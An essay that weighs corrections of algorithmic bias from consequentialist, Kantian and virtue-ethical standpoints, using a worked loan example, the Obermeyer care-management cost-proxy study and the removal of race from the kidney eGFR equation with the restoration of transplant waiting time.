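# The Ethics of Correcting Bias in Machine Learning Models: Consequentialist, Kantian and Virtue-Ethical Assessments

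## What correcting a biased model involves, and three ways to judge it

A machine learning model is a program that derives its rules from examples. Developers supply records of past cases, such as loans and whether the borrowers repaid them, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its predictions fit the records. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use these predictions to make decisions about people, but they often serve some demographic groups worse than others. Correcting bias, or "debiasing", means changing the data, the model or its outputs to reduce such a difference.

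"Bias" has a neutral sense, any systematic departure from a standard, and a moral one. Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, warn that companies can retreat into the neutral sense to avoid answering for harm. Ethics is concerned with the moral sense, in which a model is biased if its errors or outputs differ between groups in a way that someone has moral reason to object to. A reason to object does not show that a given correction is right, because corrections also have downsides, and the people who bear them may have done nothing wrong. Philosophers mostly judge such choices by their outcomes (consequentialism), by what the decision-maker owes each person (Kant's ethics) or by the character they express (virtue ethics). All three verdicts depend on where the bias came from and on some fairly simple arithmetic.

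### Where the bias comes from

Every model predicts a target variable, which is often a stand-in for what its users care about. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay a particular loan. But in their study of US credit scores, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account. At a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime loans, about 18% of people default on some account, while the chance of default on an individual new loan is around 2%. If members of one group tend to pay phone bills late but keep up with their mortgages, a model with the broader target will underrate them as mortgage borrowers, even if it predicts that target accurately.

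Unrepresentative data cause a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes two requirements that people often confuse. One is that the training data mirror the population, and the other is that they contain enough members of each group for the model to work equally well on all of them. A sample can meet the first requirement but not the second. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a proportional sample of 5,000 people contains 100 of its members, which may be too few for the model to learn much from.

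Labels can also be biased. A label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to reproduce, and sometimes that record is itself a prejudiced judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who wants reliable staff and relies on references from earlier employers, who were quicker to call a woman unreliable than a man with the same number of absences. This bias is hard to detect with the system's own data because, as Barocas (2019) points out in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, the tainted records also serve as the ground truth for testing, so the model appears to perform well.

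The last source of bias is accurate data about an unequal society. Black Americans have less wealth and lower incomes on average than white Americans, in part because of past discrimination, so a lender's model will score Black applicants lower on average even if it never receives anyone's race. The objection is to the inequality itself and to how the lender uses data that reflect it.

If the target, the sample or the labels are at fault, a correction can make the model both more accurate and fairer. With this last source of bias, however, the data are accurate, so a correction has to move decisions away from the best available prediction, which leaves someone worse off.

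### Two groups of borrowers

In a hypothetical example, a model gives a high or low score to each of 1,000 loan applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 30% of low scorers would repay.

| Group | High scorers | High scorers who repay | Low scorers | Low scorers who repay | All who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 480 | 400 | 120 | 600 |
| B | 200 | 160 | 800 | 240 | 400 |

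The score is calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in every group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hedden holds that calibration is the only statistical measure that fairness requires, because without it the same score would be different evidence about different people. The base rate, the share of a group that actually has the outcome, is 60% in group A and 40% in group B.

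Suppose the lender approves high scorers only. It accepts 60% of group A and 20% of group B, so it violates demographic parity, which demands equal rates of selection across groups. Among the people who would repay, it accepts 480 of 600 in A (80%) and 160 of 400 in B (40%). That violates equal opportunity, the measure that Hardt and colleagues proposed, which demands equal rates of selection among those in each group who truly qualify:

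Pr(approved | would repay, group A) = Pr(approved | would repay, group B)

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" proposes equal opportunity as an improvement on demographic parity, for two reasons. First, a lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out a predictor that approves exactly the people who will repay, which equal opportunity always allows.

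The remaining measure, the false positive rate, covers the opposite error. It is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly predicts will have it. Here, that is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves, which is 120 of 400 in A (30%) and 40 of 600 in B (about 7%). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly gives the denominator as everyone *predicted* to have the trait. Using that denominator gives the false discovery rate, which is 20% in both groups in this example, so a reader who confused the two rates would miss the disparity. Equalized odds is the stricter requirement that the groups have equal false positive rates as well as equal acceptance rates for good borrowers. When base rates differ, an imperfect score cannot both be calibrated and satisfy equalized odds, so whoever corrects a model has to choose what to equalize.

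### Three places to make the correction

Developers can intervene before, during or after training. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, gives reweighting, fairness constraints and changed thresholds as the standard examples.

Reweighting changes how much each training record counts. In the loan data, half of the 2,000 applicants repay. If repayment were unrelated to group, each group would contain 500 repayers and 500 defaulters. Group B has only 400 repayers, so the developer counts each of them as 500/400 = 1.25 people and each of B's 600 defaulters as 500/600 ≈ 0.83. Group A gets the reverse weights. Both groups now have the same weighted repayment rate, so a model trained on these records is less likely to treat membership of B, or anything correlated with it, as a warning sign. Whether this is honest depends on the source of the gap. The weights undo some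 of the damage if prejudiced record-keepers produced the gap, but if the gap is real, the developer is deliberately teaching the model something false.

A simpler use of weights gives a small group's records more influence, in the hope that the model will learn to predict that group better. This can fail when the records contain too little information, because weighting adds none. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tried this weighting on US credit reports and also trained a separate model for each group. Neither step did much to close the gap in accuracy, because much of the problem was in the reports themselves, which contain little information about people with few past loans.

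A fairness penalty works during training. Ordinary training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how costly the model's mistakes are. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study lending policies that minimize a mixture instead:

(1 − λ) × (the lender's loss) + λ × (unfairness)

At λ = 0 the lender ignores fairness, and at λ = 1 it ignores its own losses. Values in between set the rate at which it trades one for the other. The result depends heavily on the definition of unfairness. An egalitarian definition counts the gap between the groups, while a Rawlsian one, after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the burden on the worse-off group.

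The loan example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender one unit and a default costs it one. Lending to enough of B's low scorers to bring its good borrowers up to 80% costs the lender about 213 units net (calculated below). The lender can close the gap more cheaply by turning away half of A's high scorers, which loses 240 repaid loans, avoids 60 defaults and so costs 180 units. Then 40% of good borrowers in each group get loans, so equal opportunity holds exactly, but nobody in B has gained. Philosophers call this levelling down, and a lender that minimizes the egalitarian mixture will choose it here because it achieves the same equality at a lower cost. The Rawlsian version gives no credit for making A worse off. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, under this version, raising the fairness weight never lowers any group's acceptance rate.

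Adjusting thresholds after training changes the score a person needs for approval without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues tested this on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with four racial groups and a lender that profits only where at least 82% of borrowers avoid default. A single cut-off for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum possible profit. Separate cut-offs that achieved equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Hardt and colleagues recommend the method only when a lender can no longer invest in better data.

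### What the correction costs, and what changes it

With only two score bands, no cut-off approves exactly 80% of group B's good borrowers. The lender has to approve all of B's high scorers and a random selection of its low scorers, much as Hardt and colleagues randomize decisions for people between two thresholds when they equalize odds. B has 400 good borrowers, so the lender must approve 320 of them, which is 160 more than it already does. Only 30% of low scorers repay, so it must make 160/0.3, or about 533, further loans, and about 373 of them default.

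(Demographic parity would be cheaper here, at 400 extra loans and 280 defaults. In the real credit data it was much the dearer of the two. Toy examples do not settle which measure costs more.)

The 373 borrowers who default are also harmed. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) model this harm through credit scores, which rise when borrowers repay and fall when they default. They examine how lending changes the disadvantaged group's average score, and find that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can raise it, leave it unchanged or lower it. If a default lowers a score as much as a repayment raises it, the 533 loans leave group B worse off on average than before the correction, even though 160 of its members got loans they deserved.

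Suppose instead that B's low scores are a measurement error, and 60% of those 800 people would repay. Group B then contains 640 good borrowers, 160 with high scores and 480 with low ones, so its base rate is 64%, higher than A's. The score was never calibrated across the groups, since people with low scores repay at a rate of 30% in A and 60% in B. The original policy was also harsher than it looked, because it accepted only 25% of B's good borrowers. Raising that share to 80% now means accepting 352 more good borrowers, which takes about 587 more loans, of which about 235 default. If the lender gains one unit per repayment and loses one per default, it gains 117 units, compared with a loss of 213 before.

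The moral question also depends on whether the score is accurate. With an accurate score, the question was whether a lender should make loans that will mostly fail so that good borrowers in a poorer group have the same chance of approval as good borrowers elsewhere. With a faulty score, the question is why the lender treats reliable people as unreliable, and a lottery seems an odd way to address that. The lender should repair the score and then lend to anyone who meets its ordinary standard. A lender that breaks even when half its borrowers repay would approve all 800. One that needs 70% to repay would still refuse them, but it would now be relying on an accurate estimate of their risk.

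A lender can't easily tell which situation it is in, because it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson got around this by following rejected mortgage applicants' other debts, such as car loans, in a dataset of 50 million consumers. They found that credit scores were 7% to 9% less accurate, on a standard measure, at predicting default for minority and low-income applicants. Noisier scores need not be too low on average, and they call for a different remedy. Suppose records of rent payments split B's 800 low scorers, whose overall repayment rate is again 30%, into 300 people of whom 180 repay and 500 of whom 60 repay. Lending to the 300 raises the share of B's good borrowers who get loans to 85%, with 120 defaults instead of the lottery's 373. Using these records is better than the lottery in every respect except the cost of getting them. Blattner and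 Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise across groups would remove about half of the gap in mortgage approvals.

Fairness measures alone cannot tell these situations apart. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases with identical statistics for group, score and outcome. In the first, the score depends directly on group membership or a proxy for it. In the second, it depends only on a factor such as income, which affects repayment and differs between groups. Most people would judge the two cases differently, but no test that uses only group, score and outcome can distinguish them. Judging a correction morally therefore requires facts about causes that these data do not contain.

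### Consequentialism

*On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) describes the consequentialist as someone who believes that "outcomes are all that matter" and assesses them from an impartial point of view. Utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill developed, is the best-known version of consequentialism. It measures outcomes by total well-being, with each person's counting equally.

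An act consequentialist applies the test to each decision. Let *g* be the average good that a repaid loan does to everyone it affects, and *d* the average harm of a default. Under the accurate score, the lottery is worth 160*g* − 373*d*, so it beats doing nothing only if a repaid loan does more than 2.3 times as much good as a default does harm. Under the faulty score, about two-thirds as much good is enough. Both *g* and *d* measure well-being, so the lender's profit is only one part of them. A first mortgage may help a poor family far more than a rich one, and a default may harm it far more.

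Consequentialists give the gap between 80% and 40% no weight in itself. It matters to them only if it causes resentment, keeps a group poor or reveals that good loans are going unmade. This puts them at odds with a good deal of fairness research, and *On Consequentialism and Fairness* argues that much of this research rests on assumptions that look problematic from a consequentialist standpoint. Utilitarians have an especially simple objection to levelling down. If the lender refuses 240 good borrowers in A and helps nobody in B, well-being falls, unless the appearance of equality does some further good.

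Ordinary model training also partly resembles utilitarianism. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022) notes that training usually minimizes the sum of errors over all individuals, while parity measures have more in common with egalitarian ideas. But summing errors treats every wrongful refusal as equally bad, whereas a utilitarian would consider how each refusal affected the person.

A rule consequentialist judges particular acts by the general rule that would have the best results if people accepted and followed it. This brings in effects that a single lender's calculations leave out. Hardt and colleagues make an argument of this kind for equal opportunity. Without that requirement, a lender that predicts poorly for a small group refuses its members and has little reason to improve. The requirement makes poor prediction cost the lender money, and the lender, unlike the applicants,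 can improve the predictions. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a fairer lending policy can also end up costing the lender less than a less fair one once borrowers' finances have responded over time. This holds, at least under the Rawlsian version, if accepting disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them less costly to the lender than rejecting them. They also warn that a lender that measures its loss by accuracy can record an improvement because borrowers' qualifications have declined, which matters to anyone who uses the lender's figures as a proxy for the general good.

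A consequentialist begins with who ends up better or worse off, by how much, and compared with which alternatives. The alternatives matter a great deal, because the lottery might pass when compared with doing nothing but almost certainly fails when compared with collecting rent records. The long-standing objection to this reasoning is that a large enough benefit to some people can justify nearly any treatment of others. This objection is strong whenever the people a correction makes worse off did nothing to cause the bias.

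### Kant's ethics

Deontologists hold that some acts are required or forbidden whatever their outcomes. The main example is Immanuel Kant, whose *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) gives several formulations of a single supreme principle of morality. Two of them are relevant to correcting a biased model.

Under Kant's formula of universal law, people should act only on a maxim that they could also will as a law for everyone. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, roughly "in this situation I will do this for that purpose". In one of Kant's examples, a man in need borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he cannot. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises and his plan would fail, so he has to want other people to keep the rule that he breaks.

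To apply the test to the lender, we consider its policy together with its reason for adopting it. "When my records misstate what people are like, I will correct them before I judge anyone" passes easily. "When it would cost money to find out which members of a small group are reliable, I will refuse them all" does badly, since a lender who might need credit or a job from someone else could hardly will that everyone act on it. "I will hold different groups to different cut-offs so that their good borrowers have equal chances" is the contested case, and the result depends largely on how we specify the purpose.

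The formula of humanity requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. A lender may use its customers to make money, and they may use the lender to buy houses, so long as each can see what the other is doing and freely agrees to it. The lottery is troubling despite its equal percentages if the lender knows that 70% of those borrowers will default, hides this from them and lends anyway to improve its fairness figures, because it then uses them merely as a means. If it tells them the odds and they decide to take the loan, the objection is much weaker. Levelling down also does badly by this standard, since the 240 good borrowers in A lose their loans for the sake of a ratio and nobody can identify a person who was helped.

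*Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (Burton, Koenig and colleagues, 2017) states the deontological case against biased models: people should be treated on their individual merits, and a model that perpetuates bias breaks that rule. This is a reasonable criticism of bias, but it offers less guidance on correcting it than it seems to, because both sides can appeal to it. An applicant from A can object that a lower cut-off for B ignores individual merit, and a good borrower from B can reply that the score already ignored it by lumping that borrower in with 799 other people.

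A Kantian therefore starts by asking what principle a correction follows and whether the decision-maker could justify it to each person it affects, including anyone it leaves worse off. The size of the total benefit does not settle these questions.

### Virtue ethics

The basic question in virtue ethics, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, is what sort of person to be. Virtues such as justice, honesty, courage and generosity are settled dispositions to notice, feel and act well. People acquire them by practice, and having them is part of human flourishing. On the usual formulation, an act is right if it is what a person of good character would do in the circumstances.

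A list of virtues does not settle what to do in a particular case. That takes practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*), which Burton and colleagues describe as the ability to evaluate a situation and respond fittingly, developed through education and experience. In the loan example, a practically wise lender would notice that the 30% figure for low scorers is an extrapolation, because the lender has never lent to them. Such a lender would also want to know why B's scores are low before choosing a measure to equalize. Making 533 random loans would not be generous in Aristotle's sense, which requires giving the right amount to the right people, because 373 of the borrowers would be left with debts they cannot pay.

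Burton and colleagues also use the tradition to show how a systematic lack of opportunities denies whole groups the chance to reach their potential. A refused loan, for example, may also deprive someone of the training or business in which they would have developed their abilities.

Critics say that virtue ethics gives no procedure, and that two decent, experienced people may disagree about B's cut-off with nothing to settle it. That is true, but the rival theories also need judgement before they can be applied. The consequentialist needs values for *g* and *d* that nobody has measured, and the Kantian has to describe the lender's maxim, where a slightly different wording can change the result. The virtue ethicist looks first at what a correction shows about the care, honesty and justice of those who make it. A developer who equalizes a figure the week before an audit and one who has spent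 months finding out why the figure was unequal may end up with the same thresholds, but the virtue ethicist judges their conduct differently.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Edenberg and Wood apply the term to an algorithm that explicitly considers such a trait or whose makers intend it to classify people by that trait. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face has an unequal effect without justification, so the user of the rule can defend it by showing a business justification. Barocas describes disparate treatment as "formal" or "intentional" discrimination and disparate impact as "unjustified" or "avoidable" discrimination. "Avoidable" refers to cases where there is a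 less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.

The two doctrines conflict in the loan example. The single cut-off formally treats everyone alike, but it accepts group B at a third of group A's rate, far below the four-fifths ratio that lawyers often use as a warning sign. The lottery for B's low scorers removes most of the disadvantage, but it depends on an applicant's group, which looks like disparate treatment. It is a group-aware correction, meaning that it uses a person's group membership to produce their score or decision. Group-blind corrections remove or hide that information, and some methods compromise by using it in training but not when scoring applicants. Using the rent records avoids the dilemma because they apply to everyone and reduce the disparity by adding useful information.

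The doctrines rest on two theories of what discrimination law is for. Under anticlassification, the law should stop people from sorting others by race or sex. Under antisubordination, it should stop practices that keep some groups beneath others. Barocas and Selbst (2016) argue in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that data mining makes the tension between these theories especially clear. Kantian ethics corresponds only loosely to the first theory, and consequentialism only loosely to the second. A Kantian can see subordination as a denial of equal dignity, and a rule consequentialist can support a flat ban on racial classification because officials have so often abused the power to classify.

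Whether US law allows disparate-impact claims depends on the statute. Supreme Court precedent recognizes them under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Fair Housing Act, as Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* notes. For credit in general, federal regulation had included an "effects test" since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account from a consumer-law group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the rule explicitly states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. When the rule came out, it was unclear whether courts would agree, according to Greenberg Traurig's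 *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

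## Two medical models: a better target and a deleted race term

Researchers have documented two corrections in American medicine in unusual detail. In the first, they changed what a model predicts. In the second, kidney specialists removed race from an equation, and the national transplant network then tried to undo the delays the old version had caused. Both corrections mainly help Black patients, but the second also has to address patients the old equation had already harmed.

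### Predicting cost in place of illness

Care-management programs give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The help is expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used tool. They had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, a combination outside researchers seldom get.

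The study covered insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 were Black and 43,539 were white. Each year the model used a patient's insurance claims from the year before to produce a risk score. The claims data included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but the developers had left race out. The hospital automatically identified patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile for the program. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

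Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for white patients, and their blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia were worse. But the model's target variable was total medical spending in the coming year, and the score was close to calibrated for that target. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average spending that year was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

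Both findings can hold because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found a difference of $1,801 a year between Black and white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They point to two likely causes. Poor patients, even insured ones, have more trouble getting to a clinic or finding time away from work and children. Race also seems to affect care directly. In one randomized trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. A Black patient therefore has to be sicker than a white patient to cost the same, and a model that predicts cost accurately will rank the Black patient too low on need.

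This complicates the view that fairness requires only calibration, because anyone who holds it still has to decide which outcome the score should be calibrated to. The hospital wanted to find people with complex health needs, but the same score corresponded to different levels of need in the two groups.

### Changing the target

To estimate the harm, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a program without the gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

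The second figure comes from a simulation that used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model has to predict, so it doesn't forecast what a better model would achieve. The simulation also only replaced white patients with Black ones, so a very sick white patient below the cut-off stayed there. Three new models that the researchers trained on the hospital's data give a more realistic estimate. None used race, and they differed only in their target. For the patients each model ranked in the top 3%, the table gives the percentage who were Black and the group's share of the hospital's costs and illness.

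| Target | Black share of top 3% | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubles the Black share and, as one would expect, finds more of the chronic illness.

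Total cost was a poor target even for a health system that runs the program partly to save money. Care management saves money mainly by preventing crises, so the relevant costs are the avoidable ones, from emergency visits and hospital stays. The patients selected by the illness model account for almost as much of this spending as those selected by the total-cost model (18.2% against 18.7%). A hospital that cared only about savings would do best with the avoidable-cost model, which also selects more Black patients than the total-cost model does.

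The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

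Relying on doctors to catch the score's mistakes would have achieved much less than correcting the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised it to 26.9%.

### Who loses a place

When a program has a fixed number of places, changing the target gives places to some patients by taking them from others. Going by the retrained models, Black patients would get 141 of 1,000 places under a total-cost target and 267 under an illness target. White patients would then have 126 fewer places. Those who miss out are ill too, and some will have several chronic diseases and could have used the nurse's help.

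A utilitarian can still approve, as long as sicker patients gain more from the program. Health systems assume they do, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that working out who will benefit most is a harder, causal problem. Some patients may be too ill for an extra appointment to make much difference. If there are many of them, a utilitarian would want a target closer to expected benefit than either cost or illness is. This would not support using total cost unless spending predicts benefit better than illness does.

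A Kantian would ask how the hospital could justify the new model to a white patient who misses out on a place. The hospital can reasonably answer that the place went to someone sicker, and that the old model would have given it to the white patient because their care had cost more, which doesn't entitle anyone to a nurse. The new rule also applies to everyone regardless of race, so a white patient who seldom saw a doctor because they had no car would move up too. The answer is weaker for people already in the program, who may have arranged their treatment around it. The hospital could meet their complaint by using the new target only for new places.

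A virtue ethicist would focus on a failure of attention. People who had to find the sickest patients used the software's "risk score" without asking often enough what it was a risk *of*. Checking this is a fairly ordinary exercise of practical wisdom. We can see why it matters without relying on any one theory, and the correction requires none of the usual sacrifices over which the theories disagree.

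The three theories agree here because the correction makes the model better at what its users say it is for. The places do more good, if the assumption about need is right. Everyone faces the same rule, and those who lose a place had it only because of a mistake. The agreement would end if the hospital openly said its purpose was to find expensive patients, because the dispute would then be about whether that purpose is acceptable. It would also end if the model could serve one group better only by serving another worse.

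The philosophers Lazar and Stone have a test for that second possibility, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged group. The care-management model passes as a predictor of cost but fails as a predictor of illness, and a simple change would remove most of the fault. The kidney equation is harder to judge by this test.

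### The race term in the kidney equation

Kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine from the blood. Doctors measure its level and put it into an equation with the patient's age and sex to get an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which indicates how fast the kidneys are filtering. The equation is a simple statistical model fitted to patient data. A healthy adult under 60 has a rate above 90 millilitres a minute, and a patient below 15 will eventually need dialysis or a transplant.

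For years, two widely used equations for estimating kidney function multiplied the result by a fixed number if the patient was Black. This raised the estimate by about 16% to 21%, according to Oza (2026), in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*. A 1999 version introduced the multiplier. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) traces it to studies with few Black patients and a false theory about racial differences in creatinine.

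The multiplier mattered most at an estimate of 20. An adult on the US kidney transplant list starts to accumulate waiting time when the estimate falls to 20 or when regular dialysis begins, and candidates with more waiting time generally get kidneys sooner. Suppose a Black patient and a white patient of the same age and sex have the same blood result, and the equation gives both 19 before any adjustment. The white patient qualifies, but a multiplier of 1.16 raises the Black patient's estimate to 22, so that patient does not yet qualify. A Black patient's unadjusted estimate had to fall to about 17 to reach 20 after the adjustment.

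In 2020 two national kidney organizations set up a task force on the question, and a new equation without race followed in September 2021. Its developers removed the race multiplier and refitted the rest of the equation. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who led that work, compared the equations with direct measurements of kidney function. The old equation overestimated function in Black participants by a median of about 4 units and was nearly right for everyone else. With the race term removed and nothing else changed, it would have underestimated function in Black participants by about 7 units. The refitted equation underestimates it in Black participants by about 4 and overestimates it in everyone else by about 4.

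The correction moved the errors around more than it removed them. Black patients' estimates went from too high to too low, and other patients' went from about right to too high. The participants had a wide range of kidney function, and the errors near the transplant threshold are probably smaller than these medians. A white patient now has to be slightly sicker than before to reach the threshold of 20. By Lazar and Stone's test, this is a burden on the advantaged group that someone has to show is reasonable.

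A utilitarian would compare the consequences of each error. Overestimating kidney function can delay a diagnosis, a referral and a place on the transplant list, while underestimating it can lead a doctor to withhold a useful drug or reduce the dose. Overestimates were especially harmful to Black Americans, who are more than three times as likely as white Americans to have kidney failure and less likely to get a transplant. Spreading the error more evenly could do more good than harm, though the accuracy figures alone are not enough to prove it.

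The transplant network relied on a different argument. In a briefing for its board, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)*, Poff (2022) describes race as a social construct and a poor proxy for genetic difference that doctors should not use in clinical decisions. This is close to a Kantian complaint, because a patient's recorded race changed what doctors believed about their kidneys, whatever the patient's body was like. A critic can reply that the equation still uses age and sex, which also apply group averages to individuals. The reply has some force, but age and sex are much more stable biological categories than race, and nobody had used them to keep a badly treated group waiting longer for kidneys.

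Better measurement would ease the conflict, as rent records did for the lender. Inker and colleagues found that adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the race-free estimate more accurate and narrowed the difference between the groups. Where a hospital can afford the test, all three theories support using it rather than arguing about which group should have the larger error.

### Giving back lost time

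The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which the nonprofit United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) administers, banned race-based estimates for its purposes from 27 July 2022. The ban did not correct the late start dates of Black patients already on the list. UNOS's *Change addressing disparity for black kidney patients takes effect* (2023) reports that in December 2022 the board voted unanimously to give these patients the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral equation. The policy began on 5 January 2023.

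Hospitals had a year to search old records. In Poff's account of the Kidney Transplantation Committee's discussion, to qualify, a candidate needed a past result that was above 20 with the race term and below 20 without it, such as 22 becoming 19. The committees first planned to make the search voluntary because hospitals with long lists might object to the work. Public commenters strongly opposed this, since a patient's chance of correction would depend on which hospital they used. The final policy required every kidney program to search its records, notify its candidates, and attest that it had finished.

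Progress was slow at first. Howell (2023), in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, counted 6,103 completed changes by early July 2023, when only 12 of 232 active programs had attested. The median change added 1.7 years of waiting time, and the largest added 16.4. By June 2025 more than 21,000 Black candidates had gained time, again with a median of 1.7 years, and 7,484 of them had received a kidney. Good Morning America reported on one of them, the doctoral student Jazmin Evans, who should have joined the waiting list in 2015 but joined in 2019. A letter in April 2023 told her that she had gained three and a half years, and doctors called her about a kidney that July.

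Even so, fewer than one in three Black candidates gained any waiting time. Some had never had an affected test, and others could not prove that they had. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients whom one hospital considered eligible. Of these, 109 gained time and 104 gained none because the necessary lab records were missing. Of the rest, 26 had already received transplants, 26 had left the list and nine had died.

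Rohan Khazanchi, who led the national study of the policy, told Oza that it favours people who had consistent access to care. Those who become ill quickly, or who first see a doctor after their kidneys have failed, have no old results to correct. The care-management model had a similar flaw, because it treated past spending as a sign of need and so overlooked people who had received little care. The kidney policy overlooks many of the same sort of people because it relies on past blood tests as proof of harm. The network could have given every Black candidate without records a standard credit of, say, a year. That would have reached more of them, but it would also have given some candidates time they never lost, putting other patients at a disadvantage.

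### The duty to repair

Changing the care-management target affects future decisions but does not help the people the model passed over between 2013 and 2015. The kidney policy is based on the further idea that an institution owes something to people its model has set back.

Deontologists have long recognized such a duty. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), lists reparation among the basic duties, alongside keeping promises. The duty applies even to honest mistakes, so someone who accidentally takes the wrong coat home from a restaurant has to return it. The people who added the race term presumably thought it made the estimate more accurate. That affects how much blame they deserve, but the candidates still lost their time.

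Aristotle treats rectification as a separate branch of justice in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. When one person has gained from another's loss, a judge restores equality by taking the gain back and returning it. The transplant list fits this account awkwardly because the loss falls on other patients, who did nothing wrong, rather than on the organizations responsible for the delay.

The best defence of the policy is that it puts Black candidates where they would have stood on the list if the same blood result had always meant the same start date. A candidate who drops a place loses an advantage that came from someone else's faulty score, much like the white patient who misses out on a care-management nurse. A Kantian can defend that to both people, since either of them would want the same correction if the error had gone against them. On this defence, each credit must match the time the person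 lost, because any excess comes from other patients who owe them nothing.

By the same reasoning, the hospital in the first case may also have more to do for the patients it overlooked. It has no queue in which to move them up, but it could identify them from its records and at least contact those who are still ill to offer them an assessment.

### Who moves down the list

Utilitarians recognize no separate duty to repair past harm, so they will judge restoring years of lost time only by its future effects.

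If the number of kidneys is fixed, places on the list are zero-sum, so a candidate who moves from tenth to sixth pushes four people down one place each. Total harm may still fall, because one long wait may do more harm than four slightly longer ones. The Markup (2025) reports that the body deteriorates faster the longer a person stays on dialysis. If so, moving delay from those who have needed a kidney longest to those who have needed one for less time reduces the total harm. But restored time can also put someone who has not yet started dialysis ahead of someone who has been on it for a year, and in that case the same argument counts against the change. A rule utilitarian would add that institutions take more care over their formulas when they know they will have to correct mistakes.

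The national study covered transplants from January 2022 to June 2025. After the restoration began, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings and then levelled off. The rate for other candidates did not change significantly, and white patients still had the highest rate. According to an accompanying editorial in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, this debunked fears that one group's gain would be another's loss.

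That conclusion is too strong. Khazanchi warned that other patients may have fared no worse than before because more kidneys became available in those years. Howell's figures illustrate this possibility. US kidney transplants rose from 24,435 in the year before July 2022 to 26,835 in the year after. White patients received 687 more, but their share fell from 41.5% to 40.4%. A group can get more kidneys than before and still get fewer than it would have without the policy. These figures include only the first six months of the restoration, so they don't measure its effect. A defensible utilitarian case is that the gains to the people who moved up outweigh losses that are probably small and spread over many others.

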